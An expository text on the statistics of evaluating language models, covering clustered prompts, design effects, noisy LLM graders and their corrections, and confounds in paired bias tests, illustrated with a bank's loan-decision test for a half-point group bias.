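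Variation between runs can be too small to change a ranking of models but still large enough to obscure a small shift. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, reports standard deviations of 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 points for Kimi 2.6 across three full runs. The paper describes this variation as small, and it didn't change the order of the models. At 1.21 points, however, detecting a half-point difference between two such agents would take about 92 runs of each. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the number of runs needed could be several times higher or lower.

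A company that cares about one task can't average its results over 500 tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each. They scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight as riskier than a punctual one. The typical standard deviation between identical runs was 1.07 points, while the average scores of the best and worst combinations differed by only 0.95 points. With three runs of each, the weaker of two combinations scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences they saw between agents would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

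The researchers used models hosted by other companies, which can change a model's version or how they route requests at any time. The variation they measured therefore includes the effects of any such changes during the few days of testing. A bank that spreads hundreds of thousands of calls over several weeks runs the same risk. It should send the group A and group B versions of each application close together in time, so that a change in the model affects both.

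## Prompts that share a template or source

Testers who need hundreds of thousands of loan applications usually write a few dozen templates and let software fill in the names, incomes and debts. Ten thousand prompts made from 50 templates carry less information than 10,000 unrelated applications, because prompts from the same template tend to get the same decision. For example, if one template describes an applicant who has just changed jobs, that detail could make the model more likely to reject each of the 200 prompts made from it.

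Test cases that share a template, passage of text or other source form a cluster. A tester with clustered cases first has to work out how many independent cases they are equivalent to.

### The design effect

The intracluster correlation measures how strongly results within a cluster resemble each other. It is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{Var}_\text{between}}{\text{Var}_\text{between} + \text{Var}_\text{within}}$$

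When the correlation is 0, knowing the template doesn't help predict the decision, and when it is 1, every prompt from a given template gets the same decision. Even a correlation of 0.05 allows large differences between templates. With an overall acceptance rate of 50%, the total variance is 0.25 and the variance between templates is 0.0125, so the templates' acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points.

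Suppose each cluster contains $m$ cases, and each case has variance $\sigma^2$. Each case in a cluster also has a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ with each of the other $m-1$. The variance of the cluster's average is therefore

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the amount by which clustering multiplies the variance. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys, where interviewers often question several people in one neighbourhood. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate.

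With 50 templates, 200 variants of each and a within-template correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 10,000 prompts therefore provide about as much information as 913 independent ones, and the true standard error is 3.3 times what the ordinary formula gives.

| Variants per template | Prompts from 50 templates | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 208 |
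| 20 | 1,000 | 513 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 913 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 991 |

The last 90,000 prompts in the table add the equivalent of 78 independent cases. More variants average out the differences between applicants within a template, but not those between templates, because there are still only 50 templates. The effective sample size can't exceed the number of templates divided by the correlation, which is 50 / 0.05 = 1,000. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same kind of limit for a single cluster of human ratings, where the number of ratings needed grows to infinity as the required effective size approaches the limit.

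The formula assumes clusters of equal size. Using the average size works reasonably well if the sizes are similar, but one very large cluster can make the effective sample size too small for the test to be useful. If one template supplied half of the 10,000 prompts and the other 49 shared the rest, the effective sample size would be about 78.

Correlations in real tests can be far higher than 0.05. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules. Across 30 models, the correlation within a rule was between 0.87 and 0.91, so the design effect was about 40 and the test was equivalent to 127 to 133 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, accounting for this correlation widened the 95% confidence interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

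### Clustered standard errors

Once the results are in, the tester doesn't need to estimate the correlation separately. A clustered standard error takes it from the data. If $s_{i,c}$ is the score of case $i$ in cluster $c$ and $\bar{s}$ is the average of all $n$ scores, then

$$\text{SE}_\text{clustered} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \left(\sum_i (s_{i,c} - \bar{s})\right)^2}.$$

To compute the clustered standard error, the tester subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up the results within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, adds the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of cases. The ordinary formula squares each case's deviation before adding.

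The order of squaring and adding matters when results within a cluster agree. Suppose the overall acceptance rate is 50% and the model accepts all five applications from one template. Each result deviates from the average by 0.5. Squaring the deviations and then adding them gives 1.25, but adding them first and squaring the total gives 6.25. If the model had accepted three and rejected two, the deviations would have mostly cancelled, and the squared total would have been 0.25. When cases are independent, the squared totals for clusters like this one average about 1.25, so the two formulas give about the same answer.

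Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three public tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage of text, and MGSM includes each maths question in several languages. The last column is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
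| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H has about a third as many questions as DROP but gives a more precise estimate of how well a model would do on new passages, because it has more passages and fewer questions about each.

The square of 3.05 is about 9.3, so DROP would need about nine times as many questions to reach the precision that the ordinary formula gives. The added questions would have to come with new passages, because more questions about the same 588 passages would help much less.

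### Clusters in a paired test

In a paired comparison, what matters is how strongly the within-pair differences are correlated across pairs that share a template. A template that makes the model equally strict with both groups doesn't add to this correlation, but one that changes the size of the bias does. For example, a template that mentions a religious charity might make the group marker more noticeable.

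*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on AI systems that edit code, defines this correlation as the share of variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks. The design effect then has the same form as before.

Kotawala measured the correlation between questions in the same subject for models compared on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The median for nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks was 0.001, but because each subject has about 859 questions, even that nearly doubled the required number of questions. The highest correlation was 0.036, for two models whose 6.6-point gap came mostly from a few subjects. It raised the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 432 to 13,621.

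Even 13,621 questions would be too few if the extra ones came from the same 14 subjects. With a correlation of 0.036, questions from 14 subjects can never provide more information than about 390 independent questions, and the comparison needs 432.

### How many templates the loan test needs

With 10% discordance, the paired loan test needs about 31,400 independent pairs. With $m$ pairs per template, the number of templates is

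$$\frac{31{,}400 \times [1 + (m-1)\rho]}{m}.$$

The correlation depends on how much the bias varies between templates, which the second column of the table gives as a standard deviation.

| Correlation of the differences | Variation in the bias between templates | Templates needed with 5 variants each | Templates needed with 200 variants each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.1 points | 7,540 (37,700 pairs) | 1,720 (344,000 pairs) |
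| 0.01 | 3.2 points | 6,530 (32,700 pairs) | 470 (93,900 pairs) |
| 0.001 | 1.0 point | 6,310 (31,500 pairs) | 190 (37,600 pairs) |

With a correlation of 0.05, using 200 variants per template instead of 5 cuts the number of templates by three quarters but requires nine times as many pairs. The best compromise depends on the relative cost of templates and pairs. If writing a template costs as much as running 100 pairs, the cheapest plan uses 2,250 templates with about 44 variants each.

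Fifty templates are too few at the two higher correlations, no matter how many variants the tester makes. At a correlation of 0.05, even unlimited variants could not lower the minimum detectable effect below 2.8 points. At a correlation of 0.001, 50 templates could just be enough, with about 84,000 pairs.

In a pilot, a tester can estimate the correlation by checking whether the templates' average differences vary more than chance alone would explain. The pilot needs many templates but only a few variants of each. Five templates would give little information about how much the bias varies between templates, however many prompts they produced.

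### Too few clusters

The clustered standard error is an estimate, and it tends to be too small when there are few clusters. With a single template, the formula always gives zero, because deviations from an average add up to zero. With five templates of equal size, the estimated variance is on average a fifth too low. Most statistical software corrects for this, but the estimate still varies widely from one test to the next.

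The usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors is also too low when there are few clusters. Statisticians instead take the threshold from the t distribution, which is wider than the normal distribution. The threshold is then 2.01 with 50 clusters, 2.26 with ten and 2.78 with five. Using the t distribution in the power calculation as well makes the minimum detectable effect 12% larger with ten clusters and 33% larger with five.

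Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with 3 to 100 clustered questions and found that confidence intervals based on clustered standard errors contained the true value less often than they should. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate was reliable at every test size. Their simulations don't establish how many clusters are enough, which depends partly on how unequal the clusters are.

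In a paired test with few templates, a tester can average the differences within each template and treat each average as one case. This makes the true number of cases obvious, and it loses no information about the average shift if every template has the same number of pairs.

### When names and templates both vary

The loan test may have a second kind of cluster. If the group marker is a name, all prompts with the same name share whatever the model associates with it, such as an age or a social class. A test that puts each of 40 names into each of 50 templates has prompts clustered by name and by template, and neither kind of cluster fits inside the other. Statisticians analyse such data with crossed random effects, using a statistical model in which each template and each name has its own random influence on the result.

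Suppose the test uses $J$ templates and $K$ names for each group. Let $\tau_T$ be the standard deviation of the bias between templates, and $\tau_N$ the standard deviation of acceptance rates between names in the same group. The variance of the measured shift is then approximately

$$\frac{\tau_T^2}{J} + \frac{2\tau_N^2}{K} + \text{noise from individual prompts}.$$

Adding templates reduces the first term but leaves the second unchanged. If names within a group differ by a standard deviation of 1 point, 20 names per group contribute a standard error of 0.32 points. The minimum detectable effect then can't fall below about 0.9 points, even with unlimited templates. Detecting a half-point shift takes at least 63 names per group.

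A standard error clustered only by template ignores the variation between names. A significant result therefore applies only to the 40 names tested, and shows that the language model treats one set of 20 differently from the other. That may be because of the groups the names represent, or because one set happens to contain more names the model associates with older people. To account for variation between names as well as templates, a tester can fit the crossed model or calculate a two-way clustered variance, which adds the variances clustered by template and by name and subtracts the part counted twice.

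### Repeated answers counted as new cases

Several answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, has 225 short scenarios, or 6,750 cases if every repeated run is counted separately. At a temperature of zero, runs of the same scenario nearly always agreed. Treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small, so the paper averages the runs for each scenario and counts 225 cases.

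Repeated answers can agree closely even when the wording or settings allow some variation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models judged whether each answer in a set was correct, ten times per answer. Across 21 combinations of model and prompt, the ten judgements were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

The correlation between two answers to the same application is the case variation divided by the total variance. In the earlier pool of borderline and clear applications, it is 0.162 / 0.25 = 0.65, so ten answers to each application count as about 1.5 independent cases. In the paired test on borderline applications, nearly all the noise comes from randomness in the answers. The correlation there is only 0.005, and ten answers count as about 9.6 independent cases, so pooling them would do little harm.

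If the applications also share templates, clustering by template accounts for the repeated answers too, because all the answers to one application belong to the same template.

### When to adjust for clustering

Almost any set of cases can be grouped so that results within a group are similar. Loan applications, for example, could be grouped by template, branch, occupation or the applicant's age. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2022), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that the decision to adjust standard errors should depend on how the researcher chose the cases and how each case was assigned its treatment, not on whether results within a group are similar.

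The first reason to adjust is clustered sampling, in which the tester uses only some of the clusters that the conclusion is meant to cover. For example, a tester might use 50 templates to represent all the ways people might write a loan application. If the bank has exactly 50 application forms and the tester uses them all, the tester doesn't need to adjust for differences between forms, provided that each form has its proper weight in the average. The tester also doesn't need to adjust if the applications are 10,000 drawn at random from the bank's files, even if those from the same branch resemble each other.

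A small bias is harder to detect when each template contains applicants from only one group. If half the templates contain only group A and the other half only group B, a template that makes the model stricter looks like bias against the group it contains. With 25 templates per group, 200 variants of each and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions on the same template, the minimum detectable effect is about 9.3 percentage points. Including both groups in every template removes this problem.

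Adjusting for clustering when there is no need makes the confidence intervals too wide. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, simulated a population of 10 million people in 100 clusters. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They drew a random 1% of the people 10,000 times. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true average effect 95% of the time. Clustered intervals were about seven times as wide and contained it every time. But if the 100 clusters had been randomly selected from 1,000, the clustered intervals would have been correct.

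The tester can't tell which situation applies from the data alone, because a sample doesn't show whether other clusters exist. The tester has to know where the cases came from and decide what the conclusion should cover. Anthropic's advice to cluster on "the unit of randomization", such as the passage of text, follows the same logic for tests built by selecting passages and then writing several questions about each.

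By this standard, Kotawala's correction for subjects isn't always necessary. It is needed to judge whether the better model would also win in other subjects. But someone who cares only about the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, in their present proportions, can treat the questions within each subject as the sample, and the 6.6-point gap is then well established. Kotawala presents the correction as a sensitivity analysis, and the result depends on how he groups the questions. Four of the nine comparisons have too few questions without clustering, six when the questions are grouped by subject, five when each subject is split in half, and all nine when they are grouped by difficulty.

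In an intermediate case, a tester might choose 50 of a bank's 100 forms at random. Differences between forms then add half as much to the variance as they would if the supply of forms were unlimited. Abadie and colleagues propose a standard error that accounts for the share of clusters in the sample. In their data on the earnings of 2.6 million Americans, which included every state, the estimated effect of attending college had an ordinary standard error of 0.0012 and one of 0.0269 when clustered by state. Their method gave 0.0035.

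### A clean run from 50 templates

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a test in which a forbidden event never occurs. By the rule of three, 10,000 independent replies without a leaked account number would put an upper limit of 0.03% on the leak rate. If the prompts come from 50 templates, with a correlation of 0.05 between replies from the same template, the effective sample size is 913 and the limit rises to 3/913, or about 0.33%. In 10 million replies, the higher limit would allow 33,000 leaks instead of 3,000.

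Kaur describes this substitution as a first-order heuristic. The design effect measures how much clustering increases the variance of an average, whereas the rule of three depends on the probability of seeing no events. Two patterns of leaks can have the same average rate and correlation but different chances of producing a run with no leaks.

Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own leak rate and those rates follow a smooth distribution. With a correlation of 0.05, the model gives a limit of about 0.13% for the 50 templates. This is lower than 0.33% because, in this model, many leaks come from templates with moderate leak rates, and 200 variants usually expose at least one of them.

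The limit is close to the heuristic if, instead, most templates never cause a leak and a few bad ones cause one about 5% of the time. Two hundred variants would almost certainly expose a bad template, so a clean run shows that all 50 tested templates are safe. It can't rule out that up to 5.8% of untested templates are bad, and the limit on the overall rate is about 0.31%.

The limit is much higher if a bad template causes a leak every time. The correlation is then 1, the 10,000 prompts provide only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the leak rate could be as high as 5.8%. A run with no leaks can't show which pattern is right, because estimating the correlation requires leaks. The tester has to take the correlation from earlier tests of similar failures or report the limits under several assumptions. Using more templates lowers the limit under all of these assumptions.

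### How much the wording matters

Instructions that a tester reuses for every application are a single template, and their wording can change a model's results considerably. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which extra spaces or polite phrases changed models' predictions, although one found larger models less affected. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) also warns that a slight rephrasing can reverse a model's choice between two options.

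Recent measurements of how rewording a prompt affects responses range from large changes to none that researchers could detect. *AlienBench* (2026) tested six wordings of a request to describe an imaginary creature from another planet, with changes as small as replacing "imagine" with "picture". The average originality score of Mistral Large 4, the most affected model, ranged from 5.16 to 7.97 across the wordings. Each average came from only ten responses, so some of that range is chance. An open-ended creative task also leaves more room for variation than a yes-or-no decision.

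*PentestEval* (2025), which tests whether models can find security weaknesses in computer systems, compared each prompt template with one paraphrase. One of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores fell by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, the largest change for any model. No score for GPT-4o or Qwen-Max changed by more than 0.07. The paper calls this limited sensitivity, which is fair for ranking models, but 0.07 is 7 percentage points, 14 times the shift in the loan example.

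*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), the study closest to the loan test, examined whom models choose to protect in difficult decisions. One model rewrote 285 prompts, and the researchers kept the 262 rewrites that two other models accepted as having the same meaning. Four tested models showed no statistically reliable shift between the originals and the rewrites. The paper cautions that other rewordings might still have an effect. The test was also too small to detect a half-point shift, which amounts to little more than one decision across 262 prompts.

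The size of the bias in a paired test can depend on the wording of the prompt. Suppose the model favours group B by half a point on average, but this figure varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 1 point. The model would then favour group A for 31% of wordings. A tester who used one of those wordings with a million applications would get a precise estimate in the wrong direction, and the standard error would not reflect the variation between wordings.

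The remedy is to use many wordings, each as a template. With a standard deviation of 1 point across wordings, the tester needs at least 31 of them to detect the half-point average, even with unlimited applications for each. Software can easily write them, but paraphrases from one program may resemble each other more than the instructions that different banks would write. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) sorts rewordings by the kind of linguistic change, such as a different word form, and tests them across 120 tasks and five models. A tester could use such categories to get more varied wordings than a single program usually produces.

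## Errors that more cases do not remove

A tester can reduce random noise by running more cases of the right kind. A systematic error pushes every measurement the same way, so it stays the same size however many cases the tester runs. In the loan test, it could come from a grader that misreads some replies, from names that signal more than group membership, or from a model update halfway through the test.

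Let $b$ be the systematic error in the measured acceptance rate and $V/n$ the variance of the random noise. On average, the squared total error is

$$\text{total error}^2 = b^2 + \frac{V}{n}.$$

When the tester compares group B with a known 50% rate, $V$ is 0.25. A systematic error of half a percentage point then equals the standard error at 10,000 applications.

| Applications | Standard error | Typical total error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true rate |
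|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.58 points | 1.66 points | 94% |
| 10,000 | 0.50 points | 0.71 points | 83% |
| 100,000 | 0.16 points | 0.52 points | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 0.50 points | almost none |

If a test has a systematic error of half a percentage point, going from 10,000 applications to a million makes the confidence interval ten times narrower but reduces the total error by only 29%. With 78,500 applications, the test would find a bias in an unbiased model 80% of the time, because it can't distinguish this error from the half-point shift it was designed to detect.

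Paired tests reach this limit sooner because they have less random noise. When 10% of pairs are discordant, the standard error falls to half a percentage point after 4,000 pairs.

### Graders that make mistakes

Ordinary software can read a one-word decision. If the model writes a letter to the applicant instead, a grader has to decide whether the letter accepts the application. The grader may be a person, a program or another language model, which researchers often call an "LLM judge".

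A grader's sensitivity is the share of real acceptances that it labels as acceptances, and its specificity is the share of real rejections that it labels as rejections. If $\theta$ is the true acceptance rate, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity, the measured rate is

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

With 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, the measured rate is 46.00% for group A and 46.44% for group B. The shift shrinks from 0.50 to 0.44 points because, when the error rates are the same in both groups, they multiply it by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ (Youden's $J$), which is 0.88 here. The test with separate applicants now needs about 202,000 applications per group instead of 157,000, or 28% more.

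The same grader's errors matter more in a paired test. If its errors on the two letters are independent, it will sometimes label two acceptances differently and create a false discordant pair. The measured discordance rises from 10% to about 19%, and the test needs about 76,000 pairs instead of 31,400.

A grader whose error rates differ between the groups can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose the model accepts exactly 50% of both groups, but the grader recognises 90% of acceptance letters to group A and 91% of those to group B. The measured acceptance rate is then half a point higher for group B, even though the model treats the groups equally. If the grader instead recognised only 89% of group B's acceptances, it would hide the real half-point bias in the loan example.

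*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how far such differences can distort a comparison. Model graders marked the answers of two older, smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but one grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower (95% interval: 7.9 to 17.3 points lower). The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones ($J$ = 0.09) but did better with Qwen's ($J$ = 0.38).

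Letters that one model writes to two groups should resemble each other more than answers from two different models do. The tester can also remove the applicant's name and group from each letter before grading, so that the grader can't react to them directly, but the letters may still differ in tone or length.

### False flags for rare behaviour

When a behaviour is rare, even a small false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose the model leaks an account number in 0.1% of its replies, and the grader catches 90% of leaks but also flags 1% of clean replies. In 100,000 replies, the grader flags 90 of the 100 real leaks and 999 clean replies. Almost 92% of the flags are false, and the measured rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate.

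If the true rate doubled to 0.2%, the measured rate would rise only from 1.09% to 1.18%. Detecting that increase would take about 222,000 replies per model, instead of the 23,500 needed with a grader that made no errors. People can correct much of this by checking all 1,089 flagged replies, which is far less work than reading 100,000, but they would not find the ten leaks that the grader missed.

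Missed cases are a bigger problem when the grader flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a grader for AI agents that carry out customers' transactions. The grader recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one batch it reported no failures. The paper concludes that nobody can bound the true rate from such a result without independent human data. If human labels showed that the grader caught 20% of leaks, 3,000 replies without a flag would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the leak rate, rather than the 0.1% for a grader that missed nothing.

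### How accurate model graders are

Recent measurements show that a grader's accuracy depends heavily on the task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made similar points. On 164 pairs that people had also labelled, its sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) asked GPT-5.2 which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and it matched the human verdict only 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect differences in taste between people rather than errors by GPT-5.2.

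Some grader error is random. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts when asked again at temperature 1. Averaging repeated verdicts reduces that noise but does not remove a consistent preference, such as one for longer answers.

Correcting for a suspected preference can also make the results worse. In one of the paper's tests, the reference ranking itself favoured longer answers. The method found 58% of the top two answers before the effect of length was removed and 52% afterward. A tester needs trusted labels to know whether a grader's preference is an error.

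Adding graders helps less when their errors are correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that such correlation can leave a large panel with only a few effective votes. By the design-effect formula, 32 graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are worth about two independent ones. If all 32 misread the same kind of letter, their majority vote on those letters will also be wrong.

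### Correcting for grader error

To correct the measured rate, the tester has people label a subset of the letters and compares their labels with the grader's. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for medical screening tests that solves the formula for the measured rate to get the true one:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

For group A, this gives (0.46 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.88 = 0.50, the correct rate.

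The correction is only as precise as the estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. With the 164 labels from the peer-review study and a true rate near 50%, uncertainty in those estimates alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, corrected the win rates of six chatbots this way, and their 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

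Dividing by $J$ also magnifies every error, so a poor grader can make the corrected estimate worse than the raw one. When Fiedler corrected the biology comparison with one set of error rates for both models, Gemma's apparent deficit grew from 12.7 points to 33.0. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Gemma ran from 63.5 points below Qwen to 52.8 above. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, although the grader's $J$ didn't differ significantly between them.

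Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, take a different approach. The tester averages the machine labels over all the letters, then subtracts the average difference between machine and human labels on the subset that people have read:

$$\hat\theta = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{Y}_i}_{\text{all machine labels}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)}_{\text{error on the human-labelled subset}}$$

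Here $\hat Y$ is the machine label, $Y$ the human label, $n$ the number of letters with only a machine label and $m$ the number with both. In the loan example, the machine labels give a rate of 46%. They are on average 4 points too low on the human-labelled subset, so the corrected rate is 50%.

Prediction-powered inference needs fewer human labels because the difference between a letter's human and machine labels is usually zero. The grader in the loan example is wrong on 6% of letters, so the difference has a variance of 0.058, compared with 0.25 for the human labels. As the number of machine labels grows, the variance of the estimate approaches 0.058 divided by $m$.

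A later version, *PPI++* (2023), multiplies the machine labels by a weight chosen from the data. The weight shrinks towards zero when the grader is poor, so the method then relies on the human labels alone. This explains why it did better than the Rogan–Gladen correction in Fiedler's biology test. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

Each method depends on how the tester chose the labelled letters. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference is biased when the true rate differs between the labelled subset and the rest. If only 30% of the labelled letters were acceptances, prediction-powered inference would estimate group A's rate at 47.6% instead of 50%. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still give 50%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for the labelled letters and the rest. Drawing the labelled subset at random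 from the test avoids this problem.

The tester also shouldn't use the same human labels to improve the grader's instructions and to correct its results. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor machine labels reduce only the precision of the estimate, provided they are independent of the data used for the correction. A grader tuned on the labelled letters would look more accurate on those letters than on the rest.

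### How many human labels a half-point claim needs

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method and proves that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction. The table applies the paper's formulas to a comparison of group B with a known 50% rate. It assumes unlimited machine labels and correct human labels. The last column uses a yes-or-no grader that is right 68% of the time for both acceptances and rejections.

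| Method | Human labels with the loan grader | Human labels with a 68% accurate grader |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 78,500 | 78,500 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 22,200 | 505,000 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 18,300 | 99,400 |
| PPI++ | 17,300 | 67,900 |

The best method reduces the number of human labels needed by 78% with the good grader and by 13% with the poor one. These figures match a rule in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) that the number falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between human and machine labels.

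With the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the poor grader is worse than using human labels alone. At a true rate of 50%, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity has to be right more than 85% of the time for the correction to improve on human labels. Lee and colleagues tested seven model graders on chatbot comparisons, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test.

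Comparing two separate groups takes about 34,600 human labels per group with *PPI++*, against 157,000 with human labels alone. Pairing helps less than one might expect, because a grader that labels single letters accurately can still be inaccurate about the difference between two letters. In the loan example, the squared correlation between human and machine labels is 0.78 for single letters but only 0.41 for differences within pairs. The second figure is just above the minimum of 0.4 that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends. At that minimum, adding machine labels makes the human sample as informative as one about 1.5 times its size.

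In the paired test, people would have to read both letters in about 18,400 pairs with *PPI++*, compared with 31,400 without a grader. Ordinary prediction-powered inference gives the machine labels full weight and would need about 35,000 pairs, more than using no grader.

The tester can reduce the number further by choosing which pairs people read. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings where the machine ratings predict them poorly. In the loan test, most of the uncertainty comes from the 19% of pairs where the grader gave the two letters different labels. If about half of the human-read pairs come from that 19%, and the tester weights the results to correct for this, about 11,500 pairs are enough, though people would still have to read 23,000 letters.

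If the grader made the same errors in both groups, far fewer labels would be needed. A thousand would estimate $J$ to within about 2%, which is enough to correct a half-point shift. But a one-point difference in sensitivity between the groups would itself create a half-point shift, and detecting that difference takes about 13,500 acceptance letters per group.

A bank can avoid the problem by making the model state its decision in a fixed format that software can read. If some replies still need a grader, it is worth paying for an accurate one, because the comparison with a known rate would need only about 3,100 human labels if the grader is wrong on 1% of letters.

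### Pairs that differ in more than one way

Even with perfect grading, a paired test measures the effect of everything that differs between the two versions, including the age or social class that a name suggests. Suppose group B's names suggest people who are, on average, five years younger than group A's, and the model's acceptance rate rises by 0.1 percentage points for each year younger a person seems. The test would find a half-point shift even if the model ignored group membership. Sampling more names would not help, because group B's names would still suggest younger people on average.

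Whether this counts as an error depends on the claim. If the bank's real applicants have the same names, the test correctly predicts that members of group B would be accepted more often, whatever the reason. The test would be wrong only if it were used as evidence that the model responds to group membership itself. The bank needs to know the cause to fix the bias, because removing every mention of the group would not help if the bias came from age.

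A name can suggest an applicant's age and occupation as well as their group. Stating the age and occupation in both versions helps separate these effects, because the model has less to infer from the name. The tester can also use several kinds of marker, such as a name in some pairs and membership of a community association in others. A shift that appears with every kind of marker is less likely to come from something else that only one of them suggests.

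Control pairs measure the side effects directly. The two versions in a control pair differ only in something that should not matter, or only in the unwanted part of the original change. To measure the effect of age, for example, the tester can swap older-sounding and younger-sounding names within group A. If the group marker is an added sentence about religion, the control can add a sentence of the same length about a hobby, because the test might otherwise measure the effect of a longer application.

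The tester then subtracts the shift in the control pairs from the shift in the group pairs. The result contains the noise of both measurements, so detecting a half-point difference at 10% discordance takes about 62,800 pairs of each kind, four times as many pairs in total as the simple paired test. A smaller set of controls can reveal only large side effects. With 31,400 control pairs and a measured shift of zero, the 95% interval would still include side effects of up to 0.35 points in either direction.

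As with flip rates, the tester has to compare the number and direction of changed decisions between the control pairs and the group pairs.

### A model that changes during the test

A company that hosts a model can update it, or its standing instructions, during a test. Suppose the tester sends all the group A applications and then all the group B applications, and the model's acceptance rate for everyone rises steadily by one percentage point over the test. The average acceptance rate will be half a point higher for group B than for group A, which would look like a bias in favour of group B.

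*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For the typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI had updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before each conversation) and made other adjustments during those periods, and users' requests may also have changed, so the variation can't be attributed to the models alone. A tester who compared one week with another would still have measured all of it.

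The remedy is to interleave the calls by sending the two versions of each application one after the other, in random order. With 314,000 calls, the steady one-point rise then adds only a few millionths of a point to the difference within each pair. Random order also keeps any advantage from going first from systematically favoring one group. If the update happens halfway through, both groups get the old model for half of their applications and the new one for the rest.

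Interleaving removes the effect of changes that affect both groups equally, but a model update can change the bias itself. If an update raised the shift from zero to one point halfway through, the test would measure half a point, which was never the true shift. The tester should record the date and model version of every call and compare the shift before and after any known update. If the company offers a fixed version of the model, it is safer to use that version for the whole test.

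A hosted grader can change too. The tester can save all the letters and grade them in random order at the end, so that both groups get the same mix of grader versions. Human labels from an earlier test may no longer describe the grader's errors, so the correction needs fresh labels from the current run.

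## What existing evaluations can resolve

Most evaluations are far too small to detect a shift of half a percentage point. Capability tests typically have a few dozen to a few thousand cases, and many studies of model behaviour have a few hundred. The main exceptions are hiring experiments, where software writes the résumés and the model replies with a single word or number.

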